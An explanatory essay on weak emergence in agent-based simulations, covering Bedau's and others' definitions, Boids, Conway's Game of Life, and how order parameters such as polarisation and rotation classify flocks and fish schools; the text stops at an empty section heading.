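# Weak emergence in multi-agent simulations and the observer's choice of description

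## What is emergence in a multi-agent simulation?

Emergence occurs when a group of interacting parts develops features that the parts do not have on their own. A tornado has a funnel shape that none of its molecules has, and it keeps that shape while air and water stream through it. In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Bedau (1997) uses the tornado as an example and describes emergent phenomena as consisting of smaller processes and arising from them, yet seeming to run by themselves. Philosophers have long puzzled over how both can be true.

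Multi-agent simulations are convenient for studying the puzzle because whoever runs one knows the parts completely. Such a simulation, or agent-based model, is a computer program in which many separate parts each follow a rule, usually about their near neighbours. A typical example is Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, which *Situating Agent-Based Modelling in Population Health Research* (Silverman, Gostoli and colleagues, 2020) uses to introduce the method. Agents from two groups live on a grid, and an agent moves to a random new square when too many of its neighbours belong to the other group. Even a fairly mild preference produces a high degree of segregation.

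A simulation of residential segregation stores where each agent lives, but not how segregated the agents are. An observer has to compute that from the stored positions, and there is more than one way to do it. The same is true of flocks and swarms, so a claim that something has emerged in a simulation depends partly on what the agents did and partly on what the observer chose to calculate.

### Agents, microstates and the microdynamic

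An agent is one of the interacting parts of a simulation, with its own state and a rule for updating that state. It can be as simple as a square on a grid that is either on or off, even though the word suggests something with a mind.

The microstate, written X, is the complete state of every agent at one moment, together with the state of the environment where there is one. For a flock in three dimensions, X contains at least three position coordinates and three velocity components per bird, so 300 birds need 1,800 numbers. The microdynamic is the rule that turns one microstate into the next:

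X(t + 1) = F(X(t))

If the program also draws random numbers, they are extra inputs to F. Bedau counts them as "external conditions", along with the starting state and anything that enters the system from outside. Given F and the external conditions, a computer can produce the whole history of the simulation, one step at a time.

### Boids and the Game of Life

Two simulations recur throughout the literature on emergence. Craig Reynolds, a computer graphics researcher, wrote the first because animating a flock by scripting every bird's path was tedious and error-prone. In Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, each simulated bird, or "boid", steers itself by three rules. An online book from Ohio State lists them under their usual modern names:

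- **Separation:** a boid turns away from nearby boids that are too close.
- **Alignment:** it turns to fly the way the nearby boids are, on average, flying.
- **Cohesion:** it heads for the middle of the group that the nearby boids form.

Reynolds called the three rules collision avoidance, velocity matching and flock centering. Velocity matching applies to speed as well as heading. At each step, every rule produces an acceleration. The program adds these in order of priority, starting with collision avoidance, until they use up the boid's maximum acceleration, and trims the last one to fit. Flock centering may therefore briefly have no effect on a boid that is about to hit something. "Nearby" boids are those inside a sphere around the boid, and their influence weakens with distance.

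Boids released near one another soon fly in roughly the same direction at roughly the same speed. Small flocks merge, and a large one can split to pass an obstacle.

Even the rule called "flock centering" does not refer to the whole flock, since its "center" is only the average position of the boids nearby. An early version of the program did use the centre of the whole flock, and the result looked wrong because the members of a widely scattered flock all converged on that point at once. Reynolds concluded that the motion people recognise as flocking depends on each boid having a limited, local view.

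The second simulation is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised and which reached the public through a magazine column by Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*. Its agents are the cells of an infinite square grid. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every tick:

- a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive;
- a live cell with any other number of live neighbours dies;
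- a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other dead cell stays dead.

All the changes happen simultaneously, and none involve chance. The reference page *Conway's Game of Life* describes each generation as "a pure function of the one before".

The best-known pattern in Life is the glider, which has five live cells (O marks a live cell):

```
. O .
. . O
O O O
```

In the first tick, the top cell and the left-hand cell of the bottom row die because each has only one live neighbour. The other three live cells have two or three live neighbours and survive. The dead cells at the left of the middle row and just below the middle of the bottom row each have exactly three live neighbours, so they come alive. There are again five live cells, in a different arrangement. After four ticks the original shape is back, one cell further down and one further to the right.

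Cells in Life only switch on and off; they cannot move. The rule contains no mention of the glider's five-cell shape, diagonal path or four-tick cycle, just as the boid rules contain no mention of a flock. But the numbers in the rule matter a great deal. Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* describes a variant in which a live cell needs exactly three live neighbours to survive, rather than the two or three in Conway's rule. Every starting pattern in that variant quickly shrinks to a few small, isolated patterns that stay still or blink.

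### Macro variables and levels of description

To say anything about the group, an observer computes a quantity from the microstate. A macro variable is such a quantity when it summarises the whole group:

V = f(X)

For example, V could be the average velocity of N birds, which f computes from the microstate X by adding up the N velocities and dividing by N. Different microstates can give the same V, so X cannot be recovered from V. A many-to-one mapping of microstates like this is called coarse-graining.

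Counting the live cells in a patch of Life discards information about their arrangement. A three-by-three patch has 2⁹ = 512 possible microstates but only ten possible counts, from 0 to 9. A count of 3 covers 84 microstates, including straight rows of three and scattered cells. The systems theorist Minati (2009) similarly writes in *Steps of the meta-structures project to model general processes of emergence (1)* that particles may behave in any way consistent with the values of macroscopic variables such as density and pressure.

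Between the single agent and the whole group there is room for intermediate quantities. A mesoscopic variable is about subgroups, such as how many birds share a heading, and it keeps more detail than a macro variable does. Take two flocks of eight birds, with each velocity written as metres per second towards the east and towards the north:

| Level | Flock A | Flock B |
|---|---|---|
| Microscopic: each bird's velocity | all eight at (6, 0) | four at (6, 8), four at (6, −8) |
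| Mesoscopic: birds sharing a heading | one group of eight | two groups of four |
| Macroscopic: average velocity | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |

Flock B could be a flock parting around a tree. Its birds fly at 10 metres per second, compared with 6 in flock A, and half of them head well north of east and half well south of it. The two flocks have the same average velocity. Counting the birds on each heading distinguishes the flocks, but this too discards information, because it doesn't record which birds are on which heading. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight birds go north, and all of them give the same count.

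Bedau says that the line between micro and macro depends on context and shifts with our interests. A living cell is a large object to someone studying the molecules inside it and a small part to someone studying the animal. In a simulation, the bottom level is clear because the programmer wrote it, but the observer still chooses how to describe the levels above it.

Some later arguments use mutual information, which is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one variable reduces an observer's uncertainty about another. If a fair coin is hidden under a cup, a truthful report of which face is up has one bit of mutual information with the coin, and the toss of a separate coin has none. For the nine-cell patch above, with all 512 microstates equally likely, the number of live cells provides about 2.6 of the nine bits needed to specify the microstate.

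### Present, detected, emergent

Discussions of emergence in simulations often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether a pattern is present in the microstates, whether a chosen description captures it, and whether it should be called "emergent".

Presence is the hardest of these to define. It requires more than a function f that picks the pattern out, because such functions are easy to define. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett gives the example of his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost, which is as well defined as a centre of gravity but useless. Dennett's test, as *Strengthening Weak Emergence* explains, is compressibility. Roughly, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter account of the data than listing them piece by piece. A lone glider passes easily. Listing every cell of a 100-by-100 grid for 200 ticks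 takes two million bits. A shorter account, which exists whether or not anyone uses it, needs only the five starting cells and the instruction to repeat the four-tick cycle, one cell further along the diagonal each time.

What an observer detects depends on its description, which consists of the variables it chooses and their resolution, time window and detection threshold. The observer may be a person, an instrument or a program. Suppose a program watches a glider and records only the number of live cells. It will record 5 at every tick, just as it would for a "boat", a five-cell pattern that never changes. If the program also records the average position of the live cells, it can tell the two apart, because the boat's average stays put while the glider's moves one cell down and one across every four ticks. But a program that looks for movement in windows of 20 ticks, and ignores any shift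 of less than ten cells in either direction, will miss the glider, which moves only five cells down and five across in that time.

An observer can also make the opposite mistake and read off a property that no agent has. The average velocity of flock B points due east, even though no bird in it is flying east. Researchers have designed more careful macro variables for flocks, such as order parameters, but in 1987 they judged flocking mostly by eye. Reynolds admitted that the success of his simulation was "difficult to measure objectively". He compared it with some published criteria and statistics for natural flocks, but perhaps gave more weight to the fact that many viewers immediately recognised it as a flock.

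Whether a pattern that is present and detected should also count as emergent depends partly on where it came from. Reynolds's program lets an animator set a "migratory urge", one direction that the script gives every boid. A flock steered this way can have the same average velocity, and even the same velocity for every boid, as a flock whose members have only matched their neighbours. But few people would call the steered flock's common heading emergent, because it was in the script.

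Whether a pattern counts as weakly emergent also depends on the definition. Bedau calls a group-level property weakly emergent if it follows from the microdynamic and the external conditions but can be derived only by simulation. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Varieties of Emergence*, uses the same term for phenomena that are unexpected given the principles governing the lower level. The two definitions can give different answers even for a glider alone on an empty grid. People who have just learned Conway's rule usually don't expect any pattern to travel. But simulating four ticks shows that the glider regains its shape one cell further along the diagonal, and from this we can calculate that it will be 1,000 cells along at tick 4,000 without simulating the rest. The lone glider therefore has a fair claim to be weakly emergent in Chalmers's sense but a poor one in Bedau's.

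## What separates weak from strong emergence?

Bedau's two "hallmarks" of emergence are that underlying processes constitute emergent phenomena and that the phenomena are nevertheless autonomous from those processes. Weak and strong emergence differ mainly in the kind of autonomy they involve. A weakly emergent property is autonomous in that it cannot be derived from the parts by any route shorter than simulation, whereas a strongly emergent property has causal powers beyond those of the parts taken together.

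### Bedau's definition, clause by clause

Bedau (1997) defines a system's macrostate as weakly emergent when it can be derived from the system's microdynamic and external conditions, but only by simulation.

The system S consists of parts whose number and identity may change, so a flock remains one system when birds join or leave it. A macrostate is a property of the whole system, such as an average heading of due north, or a fact about its behaviour, such as growing for ever. Bedau requires a macrostate to be "structural", meaning it consists entirely of the states and arrangement of the parts.

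The microdynamic D is the update rule, and the external conditions are its inputs. In Life, the only input is the starting pattern. Chance events also count as inputs, so even a random simulation has derivable macrostates, because anyone with the list of random numbers could replay the run. Outside a computer, nobody has such a list or knows everything that will enter an open system, so Bedau says that weakly emergent states of open or random systems are predictable only "in principle".

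Deriving P "by simulation" means applying D to the starting microstate, then repeatedly to each result, and checking whether P holds. The effort grows in proportion to how far ahead one looks. Some systems allow a shortcut, such as Spreading Life, an example Bedau gave later. In it, a dead cell comes alive if at least one neighbour is alive, and live cells never die. From a single live cell, life fills a square that grows by one cell in every direction per tick, so after t ticks there are (2t + 1)² live cells. The formula works as quickly for a million ticks as for three, so the number of live cells is not weakly emergent.

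Bedau calls his condition metaphysical rather than epistemological because it concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If a mathematician discovered a shortcut for deriving a macrostate that people had called weakly emergent, then on Bedau's view it never was weakly emergent. The limits of human minds and computers don't matter. He imagines a "Laplacian supercalculator", after Pierre-Simon Laplace's idea of an intellect that could work out the whole future from the present state of the universe. Even if its answers looked instantaneous to us, it would still have to go through every step to derive a weakly emergent property.

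In a later draft, Bedau makes the boundary less sharp. Some properties can be derived without simulation, but the derivation is impractical to use, and others require a simulation that is unfeasible or infinite. He therefore describes weak emergence as a spectrum and admits that focusing on one point along it is somewhat arbitrary.

### Three cases

The R pentomino is a five-cell pattern in Life:

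```
. O O
O O .
. O .
```

The R pentomino has as many live cells as the glider but behaves very differently, spreading irregularly and throwing off gliders. Bedau asks whether its number of live cells grows without limit. Some patterns do grow this way, such as the "glider gun", which emits a new five-cell glider at regular intervals. Nobody knows how to tell whether the R pentomino does just by studying its shape. When people ran it, it settled after 1,103 ticks into still and blinking patterns that fit inside a region of 51 by 109 cells, not counting the gliders that had flown away. Bedau counts this limit on its growth as weakly emergent.

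As far as anyone knows, the first 1,103 ticks have to be simulated. After that, the still patterns stay as they are, the blinking ones alternate, and the escaped gliders keep moving along their diagonals. Anyone who has the pattern at tick 1,103 can therefore calculate what it will look like at tick 1,000,000 without simulating the ticks between.

Bedau's second case is the property of quickly spawning a glider. He suggests defining it as producing, within the first 100 ticks, a glider that survives for at least 12 ticks. We can tell without a simulation that an empty grid lacks this property and that a lone glider has it. For most random starting patterns, Bedau says, the only way to find out is to run them. Of the two he illustrates, one was producing a glider by tick 26, while the other had produced none by tick 115. The same property can therefore be weakly emergent in one pattern and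 not in another.

An observer can run many random patterns in Life and estimate the proportion that quickly produce gliders. This proportion is a small statistical law about Life, and it illustrates what Bedau means by autonomy. People discover such laws by watching gliders. The laws would be hard to find in a complete history of every cell because it would contain so much accidental detail.

The third case is a model of evolution by the physicist Norman Packard. Agents live in a two-dimensional world and need to find food. Their genes determine how they respond to what they sense nearby, and the genes can mutate when an agent reproduces. In earlier runs with fixed mutation rates, low rates kept the population on one strategy, and high rates produced a constantly changing mixture of unrelated strategies. The transition came at rates between about 0.001 and 0.01, and populations did best at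 rates just below the transition.

Bedau and a colleague then gave each agent an extra gene that set the agent's mutation rate and could itself mutate. They expected natural selection to push the rates towards the transition, and it did. In a typical run, the rates stayed fairly high for 20,000 steps, fell over the next 20,000, and remained near the transition. Less food went uneaten as the rates fell. In control runs where the mutation-rate genes drifted at random, the rates moved in no consistent direction.

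At step 333,333 of a longer run, the experimenters scrambled the genes that controlled every living agent's behaviour. The amount of uneaten food rose sharply because the population had lost the behaviour its ancestors had evolved. Mutation rates then climbed, although the program contains no rule that raises them after a disaster. By the time the rates peaked, the agents were already much better at finding food, and eventually both the rates and the amount of uneaten food returned to their earlier levels.

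Bedau says that this behaviour is "clearly" weakly emergent, even though the researchers had predicted its general direction. They based their prediction on earlier runs, whereas a derivation in his sense has to start from the microdynamic and the external conditions alone. But the only evidence that no shorter derivation exists is that the interactions are very complicated and nobody has found one.

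### What the halting problem proves

Bedau also argues mathematically that Life is full of weak emergence. Streams of gliders can carry signals, and groups of glider guns and "eaters", which destroy gliders, can work as logic gates. Conway proved that a universal Turing machine, a device that can run any algorithm, can exist as a pattern in Life. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. It follows that no algorithm can tell, for every Life pattern, whether it will ever settle down, because people could use such an algorithm to solve Turing's problem by translating programs into patterns.

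But this result is about all patterns at once, and little follows from it about a single finite pattern such as the R pentomino. For any single pattern, one of two one-line programs gives the right answer, either the one that prints "it settles" or the one that prints "it never settles", even if nobody knows which. For the R pentomino, it is the first.

The halting problem also doesn't show that finding a pattern's state at, say, tick 1,000 requires simulation. Simulating 1,000 ticks always gives the answer, and whether a quicker method exists is a separate question. Nor does simulation solve the halting problem. It will eventually reveal that a pattern settles, if it does, but if the pattern never settles, an observer could wait for ever without finding that out. This undecidability also depends on the grid being infinite. A finite grid has finitely many microstates, so every run must eventually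 repeat, and an algorithm can in principle detect when.

Bedau concedes that he knows of no proof that the R pentomino's behavior can be derived only by simulation. He argues that such claims can still have strong empirical support, like other scientific claims without proofs. This seems reasonable, but a derivation that avoids simulation could overturn any such claim.

### Strong emergence and downward causation

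Bedau contrasts his view with a 1994 definition by the philosopher Timothy O'Connor. A property P of a complex object is emergent in O'Connor's sense if it meets four conditions:

- P supervenes on the properties of the parts, so the object could not differ in P without some difference in its parts.
- None of the parts has P.
- P is distinct from every structural property of the object.
- P has a direct "downward" influence on the behaviour of the parts.

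The third condition excludes everything that Bedau calls weakly emergent, because his macrostates are all structural. He objects most to the fourth, although he accepts a milder form of downward causation. In his later example, a glider gun fires every 46 ticks. One cell in the gliders' path comes alive as each glider arrives, stays alive for four ticks, and is then dead for 42. The gun causes this rhythm through a chain of cells that all follow Conway's rule. In O'Connor's kind of downward causation, by contrast, the whole would influence its parts in a way that the combined powers of those parts could not explain.

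Bedau finds strong emergence logically possible but "uncomfortably like magic", because the new power seems to come from nothing. He also thinks it is irrelevant to science. Philosophers who wanted scientific examples kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, most of them about 25 years old when he wrote. His later draft discusses another problem, the "exclusion" argument. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that if every physical event already has a sufficient physical cause, an additional emergent cause is redundant. Weak emergence avoids this problem because the gun consists of its cells acting together, so the gun and the cells don't compete as causes.

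Defenders of strong emergence usually deny that lower-level physical causes are always sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes two of their replies to the charge that new powers would be inexplicable. One is that physicists have added fundamental laws before, including those of electromagnetism, when the known laws could not explain their observations. The other is that particles may have hidden dispositions that only certain structures trigger, so the new power would not come from nothing.

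The philosopher Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, adds the example of the weak nuclear force, which physicists proposed after a form of radioactive decay appeared to violate conservation laws. She argues that, since an atomic nucleus is a complex object, there is no general scientific objection to forces that appear only in composite things. Similar experiments could in principle provide evidence of strong emergence.

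These replies answer the objection that strong emergence is magic better than the objection that it lacks evidence. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin wrote in 1992 that there was "not a scintilla of evidence" for such new powers. Wilson thinks this is overstated, but her own case for strong emergence concerns free will, and she sees little support for it at present in complex systems without minds.

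The distinction is simpler in a simulation because the programmer has written the whole microdynamic. Strong emergence in O'Connor's sense would require a cell in Life to change in a way that Conway's rule does not dictate, and anyone who saw this would suspect a bug. Nobody wrote the rules for a real flock, so scientists could conceivably discover strong emergence there.

### Other uses of "weak" and "strong"

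Bedau later added a broader category, nominal emergence, which covers any property of a kind that wholes can have and their parts cannot. A circle is made of points, and no point has a shape, so being a circle is nominally emergent. But it is not weakly emergent, because it follows immediately from all the points being the same distance from a centre. Weak and strong emergence are separate subsets of nominal emergence, so a variable must be nominally emergent to qualify as either. How closely the headings in a flock agree is nominally emergent, because agreement requires more than one bird. The flock's average velocity arguably is not, since each bird also has a velocity.

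In *Types and Forms of Emergence*, the computer scientist Fromm reports that Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from the low-level laws. Unlike O'Connor's definition, this one does not require the phenomenon to have causal powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Chalmers has expressed sympathy for the view that conscious experiences are strongly emergent but cause nothing. Fromm writes that Bedau and Chalmers use "weak" and "strong" in the same sense, but the lone glider, which is unexpected yet easy to predict, shows that they mean different things by "weak".

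Wilson defines weak and strong emergence by causal powers. A weakly emergent feature has some but not all of the powers of the physical feature it depends on. Someone's thirst, for example, would still have made them reach for a drink if the underlying brain state had been slightly different. A strongly emergent feature has at least one new power. She argues that Bedau's simulation test does not by itself establish weak emergence, because someone who thinks a pattern is nothing more than its parts could accept that deriving it requires a simulation. She still thinks gliders and flocks may be weakly emergent, because specifying them takes fewer independent quantities than specifying their parts.

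People who build simulations often use "weak" and "strong" to refer to feedback. Fromm sorts emergence into four types and calls the second, in which the group influences its members, "weak"; his examples include flocks. But the biologist Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, treats a loop from the parts to the whole and back as a sign of strong emergence. Reynolds's early flocking program had such a loop, since every boid steered towards the centre of the whole flock. By Bedau's standards this was not strong emergence, because the group's influence on each boid was written into the microdynamic.

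| Author | "Weak" | "Strong" | A lone glider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedau | derivable, but only by simulation | has irreducible causal powers | has a poor claim to be weak |
| Chalmers | unexpected, given the low-level principles | not deducible even in principle | weak, if unexpected |
| Wilson | has only some of the powers of its physical base | has at least one new power | plausibly weak |
| Fromm | involves feedback from group to members | irreducible even in principle | "multiple", a type between weak and strong |
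| Schmickl | a model based on the low-level rules can explain it | no such model can explain it | weak |

### Does a failed prediction show strong emergence?

Schmickl argues that we should presume an emergent property to be strong until someone explains it with a model based on the low-level rules. He thinks that several properties of Life have not been explained this way, and that the best candidate for strong emergence is an ordinary property, the long-run proportion of live cells.

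He filled a 201-by-201 grid at random, with starting densities of live cells from 0% to 100% in 1% steps, and ran each density 30 times for 5,000 ticks. When the starting density was between about 7% and 70%, the final density was nearly always close to 2.9%. Populations that started below about 3% or above about 80% usually died out.

Schmickl then tried to predict the long-run density from the rule without simulating. Live cells with four or more live neighbours die, and dead cells with three come alive, so he reasoned that the population should balance when cells have about 3.5 live neighbours out of eight. That gives a density of 43.75%, about 15 times too high. The same reasoning worked much better for three variants of Life. It predicted densities of 56%, 31% and 56%, and the simulations gave 51%, 27% and 48%.

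Schmickl sketched a mesoscopic model that divided the grid into empty, frozen and active areas, but he could not derive seven of its ten parameters from the rule. A standard equation for animal populations matched the results only after he fitted it to simulation data. He suggests, but does not claim to prove, that the long-run density is strongly emergent.

The main problem with this argument is that Schmickl did not allow his predictive models to use simulation. If a property is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, it cannot be derived without simulation, so these failures are what we would expect from weak emergence. Each of Schmickl's runs, however, did derive a final density from only the rule and a starting pattern. Wilson notes more generally that prediction also fails in artificial systems where strong emergence is clearly not at issue.

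His prediction was also a rough one. If each cell is alive with probability p, independently of the others, Conway's rule gives the expected density at the next tick:

p′ = p[28p²(1 − p)⁶ + 56p³(1 − p)⁵] + (1 − p)[56p³(1 − p)⁵]

The first part counts live cells that survive with two or three live neighbours, and the second counts births. The numbers 28 and 56 are how many ways there are to choose two and three neighbours out of eight. According to this formula, a population could hold steady at a density of about 37%, which is still far too high. The formula is correct for the first tick after a random start, but then the live cells form patterns and are no longer independent. The prediction fails because it ignores the arrangement of the cells, which the rule and the starting pattern completely determine.

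The formula also helps explain why very dense populations collapse, which Schmickl's model could not. After one tick, the expected density is 5.4% for a random grid that started 70% alive, 2.6% for one that started 75% alive, and 1.0% for one that started 80% alive. In Schmickl's runs, random populations below about 3% tend to die out. The cells alive after that tick are not randomly arranged, so the comparison is only approximate, but simple overcrowding seems to explain most of the collapse.

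In one of Schmickl's variants, which Bedau had also studied, a cell is born or survives only if it has exactly two live neighbours. Schmickl predicted the density of live cells to within about four percentage points, while Bedau says that only simulation can reveal exactly which cells will be alive. So in the same run, the density can be roughly predictable from the rule while the exact pattern of live cells is weakly emergent.

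Schmickl proposes training an AI to predict such densities directly from the rules. If the AI succeeded for enough rules and starting conditions, he would reclassify the properties as weakly emergent. What he counts as strong emergence therefore depends partly on which models people have built, and it includes much of what Bedau calls weak emergence.

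## How can one run look both ordered and disordered?

The same flock can look ordered by one variable and disordered by another, just as one variable computed from a run of Life can be more predictable than another. Researchers usually measure order with an order parameter, a macro variable that is near zero in disorder and large when one particular kind of order is present. A group with a different kind of order can therefore score zero.

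### Polarisation and rotation

The most common order parameter for flocks is polarisation, the length of the average unit heading. To compute it, replace each agent's velocity with an arrow û of length 1 that points the same way, and average the arrows:

P = (1/N) |û₁ + û₂ + … + û_N|

The polarisation P is 1 if all N agents head the same way and 0 if their headings cancel out. The two flocks of eight birds described earlier have the same average velocity but different polarisations, 1 for flock A and 0.6 for flock B.

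Rotation is the average angular momentum about the group's centre, scaled so that its maximum is 1. If r̂ is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the centre towards an agent, then:

M = (1/N) |r̂₁ × û₁ + r̂₂ × û₂ + … + r̂_N × û_N|

For agents in a plane, each product is the sine of the angle from r̂ to û. An agent moving anticlockwise around the centre contributes 1, one moving clockwise contributes −1, and one heading straight in or out contributes 0.

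*Harmonic Theory of Behavior* (2026) scales rotation differently, giving more weight to agents that are fast or far from the centre. Suppose six evenly spaced agents circle anticlockwise at a distance of 1, while three others circle clockwise at the same speed but at a distance of 2. The formula above gives a rotation of 0.33, and the weighted one gives 0.

### Six agents on a circle

The roboticists Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, give an example in which six evenly spaced agents move anticlockwise around a circle of radius 1 at speed 1. (The angles printed in their paper are multiples of 30 degrees, which would put all six on one half of the circle. Even spacing requires multiples of 60.)

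Each agent's heading is at right angles to the line from the centre, so the headings are also 60 degrees apart. Agents on opposite sides of the circle head in opposite directions, so the six headings cancel and polarisation is always 0. But all six agents are moving directly around the centre, so rotation is 1. A detector that uses only polarisation would report disorder for as long as the agents kept circling.

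Vega and Nowzari apply three other tests:

- **Milling** requires the agents to be moving and to have a "circliness" of 0. Circliness is the difference between the largest and smallest distances from the centre, divided by the smallest.
- **Aggregation** requires a "compactness" of 0. Compactness is 1 minus the share of the group's area that the agents' bodies fill, where the group's area is that of the smallest convex shape around them.
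- **Diffusion** requires even spacing. The measure is 1 − e^(s/d), where d is the average distance from an agent to its nearest neighbour and s is the standard deviation of those distances.

The table gives the results for the six agents, assuming that each has a body of radius 0.1.

| What the observer computes | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation of all six | 0 | disordered |
| Polarisation of two neighbours | 0.87 | mostly aligned |
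| Rotation | 1 | rotating |
| Circliness, with average speed 1 | 0 | milling |
| Compactness | 0.93 | not aggregating |
| Evenness of spacing | 0 | diffusing |

None of these values depends on what produced the circling. The verdicts are compatible, since a group can mill and be evenly spaced at the same time. The label "diffusing" can mislead, however, because these six agents always stay the same distance apart rather than spreading out. Three touching pairs of agents, scattered anywhere, would pass the same test.

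The second row of the table comes from an observer who sees only two neighbours on the circle. Their headings are just 60 degrees apart, so they look fairly well aligned. Timing matters too. The agents take about 6.28 seconds to go around, so every 1.05 seconds each one reaches the place where the next one was. An observer who takes a picture at that interval and cannot tell the agents apart will see six dots that never move.

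Using both polarisation and rotation solves the problem for this circle but not for every circle. Suppose that every second agent reverses direction and that agents can pass through one another. Three now circle each way, and polarisation and rotation are both 0. *Topological Data Analysis of Biological Aggregation Models* (Topaz, Ziegelmeier and Halverson, 2014) describes a measure that other researchers introduced to detect such "double mills". It ignores which way each agent circles, so it equals 1 here. But it doesn't fall to zero in disorder, because agents with random headings in a plane score 0.64 on average. Topaz and colleagues remark that researchers have designed many order parameters already knowing which pattern they wanted to detect.

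Other measures can detect order when headings cancel in other ways. If half the agents go east and half go west, polarisation is 0 but nematic order is 1. *Polar vs. apolar alignment in systems of polar self-propelled particles* (2013) defines nematic order by doubling every heading angle before averaging. If a quarter of the agents go in each of the four compass directions, nematic order is also 0, and the observer has to multiply the angles by four to detect the pattern. *Spatially heterogeneous noise restructures flocking into geometry-locked and vortex states* (2026) includes a fourfold measure of this kind alongside polarisation and a separate measure for vortices. Our six circling agents score 0 on both the twofold and fourfold measures. They would score 1 on a sixfold measure, but so would six agents flying straight outwards from the centre.

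When a group contains different kinds of agents, an observer can also measure each kind separately. *Flocking Beyond One Species* (2025), a study of two species of particle, computes polarisation both for all the particles and within each species. If the two species fly in opposite directions in equal numbers, the overall value is 0 and the value within each species is 1.

### Swarm, torus and parallel groups

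Biologists use polarisation and rotation together to classify animal groups. Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2002), in *Collective Memory and Spatial Sorting in Animal Groups*, simulated 100 agents in three dimensions. Each agent turned away from others that were too close, aligned with those in a surrounding "zone of orientation", and moved towards those further out, in a "zone of attraction". The agents started with random positions and headings, and the researchers ran each combination of zone widths 30 times. They found four kinds of group:

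- a **swarm**, which stays together but has low polarisation and low rotation;
- a **torus**, in which agents circle an empty core, with low polarisation and high rotation;
- a **dynamic parallel group**, which has high polarisation and low rotation, and whose members keep changing places;
- a **highly parallel group**, which has very high polarisation and low rotation, and whose members mostly keep their places.

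An observer who measured only polarisation could not tell the torus from the swarm.

Couzin and colleagues then changed the zone of orientation during a run, spending 2,000 steps at each width. As the zone's outer radius grew from 1, the swarm became a torus at about 1.5 and a parallel group beyond 2.5. When the radius shrank again, the group stayed parallel until about 1.5 and then became a swarm, without forming a torus. At a radius of 2, agents following the same rules could therefore form either a torus or a parallel group, depending on the group's history.

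Tunstrøm, Katz and colleagues (2013), in *Collective States, Multistability and Transitional Behavior in Schooling Fish*, looked for these states in real fish. They filmed groups of 30, 70, 150 and 300 golden shiners in a shallow 2.1 by 1.2 metre tank. They ran seven 56-minute sessions for each of the smaller group sizes and three for the groups of 300.

The researchers had to choose thresholds to classify the schools. They called a school polarised if its polarisation was above 0.65 and its rotation below 0.35, milling if its rotation was above 0.65 and its polarisation below 0.35, and a swarm if both values were below 0.35. They called everything else "transitional".

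| Number of fish | Time polarised | Time milling | Changes of state per minute | Longest spell of milling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 57% | 3% | 2.0 | 17 seconds |
| 70 | 26% | 18% | 1.4 | 110 seconds |
| 150 | 18% | 36% | 1.2 | 708 seconds |
| 300 | 5% | 45% | 0.8 | 1,245 seconds |

If we count only the polarised state as order, order seems to almost disappear as the groups get larger. If we count milling too, the share of time the fish spend in an ordered state falls only from 60% to 50%. Individual fish may have been behaving the same way in both states. Tunstrøm and colleagues measured polarisation within about three body lengths of each fish, and at that scale polarised and milling schools looked nearly identical. The same thing happens when we see only two neighbours on the circle.

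The researchers report that moving the thresholds did not change their results qualitatively, but the thresholds still affect what counts as an event. Schools entered the transitional region for more than a second 4,119 times, but only 47% of these visits ended in a different state. The researchers also tested whether crowding caused milling by putting 30 fish in a tank a tenth of the size. The fish did not mill more, although they spent less time polarised.

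Recent work still uses these two measures. *dewi-kadita* (2026), a software library for simulating fish schools, uses them to identify Couzin's four states and adds measures of how widely the headings are spread. *Noise-Induced Collective Memory in Schooling Fish* (2025) uses them to follow a simulated group that switched from milling to swimming in one direction. Averaging each measure over that whole run would mix the two states.

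Rotation can be harder to interpret in other animals. In *Emergent dynamical phases and collective motion in termites* (2025), researchers found that disordered groups had more rotation than clustered groups but less than milling groups. They therefore paired rotation with a second measure, the spread of the termites' turning angles, which was highest in the clusters and lowest in the mills.

### How much order appears by chance?

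Polarisation can also suggest order where there is none. When N agents choose their headings at random, the arrows rarely cancel exactly. The squared length of their sum is N plus a term for each pair of agents, and these terms average out to zero, so the sum is typically about √N long. Dividing by N gives a polarisation of roughly 1/√N. The average in a plane is slightly lower:

expected P ≈ (√π / 2) / √N ≈ 0.89 / √N

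The average polarisation of agents facing in random directions is about 0.36 for six agents and 0.09 for a hundred. By polarisation alone, six agents circling in perfect formation look less ordered than six facing in random directions.

The thresholds that Tunstrøm and colleagues chose would not work for a group of six. With random headings, six agents would have a polarisation above 0.35 in about half of all snapshots and above 0.65 in about 7%. With random headings and 30 agents, the size of the smallest group in the fish study, polarisation would average only 0.16 and would exceed 0.65 in fewer than one snapshot in 100,000.

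The baseline also depends on which directions the agents can point in. *Clustering and ordering in cell assemblies with generic asymmetric aligning interactions* (2020) contains a calculation for cells on a ring, where each cell can point in only two directions. With six cells, that baseline is 0.31 rather than 0.36.

*Dynamical order and many-body correlations in zebrafish* (2024) describes a group of just three fish that switches between schooling, milling and swarming. Three random headings in a plane have an average polarisation of 0.52, so a value near 0.5 in a single snapshot of three fish is little evidence of schooling.

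Measures of rotation have a similar problem. *Emergent collective behavior of cohesive, aligning particles* (2025) calculates a milling parameter for clusters of simulated particles in two ways. The first averages over clusters and time before discarding the direction of rotation, so clockwise and anticlockwise motion can cancel. The second discards the direction first, which prevents cancellation but also gives high values to scattered particles that are not milling. The paper notes that ignoring small clusters could remove these cases, but does not pursue this because the second measure also fails to separate two kinds of worm-shaped cluster, only one of which rotates.

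### Does flocking begin gradually or abruptly?

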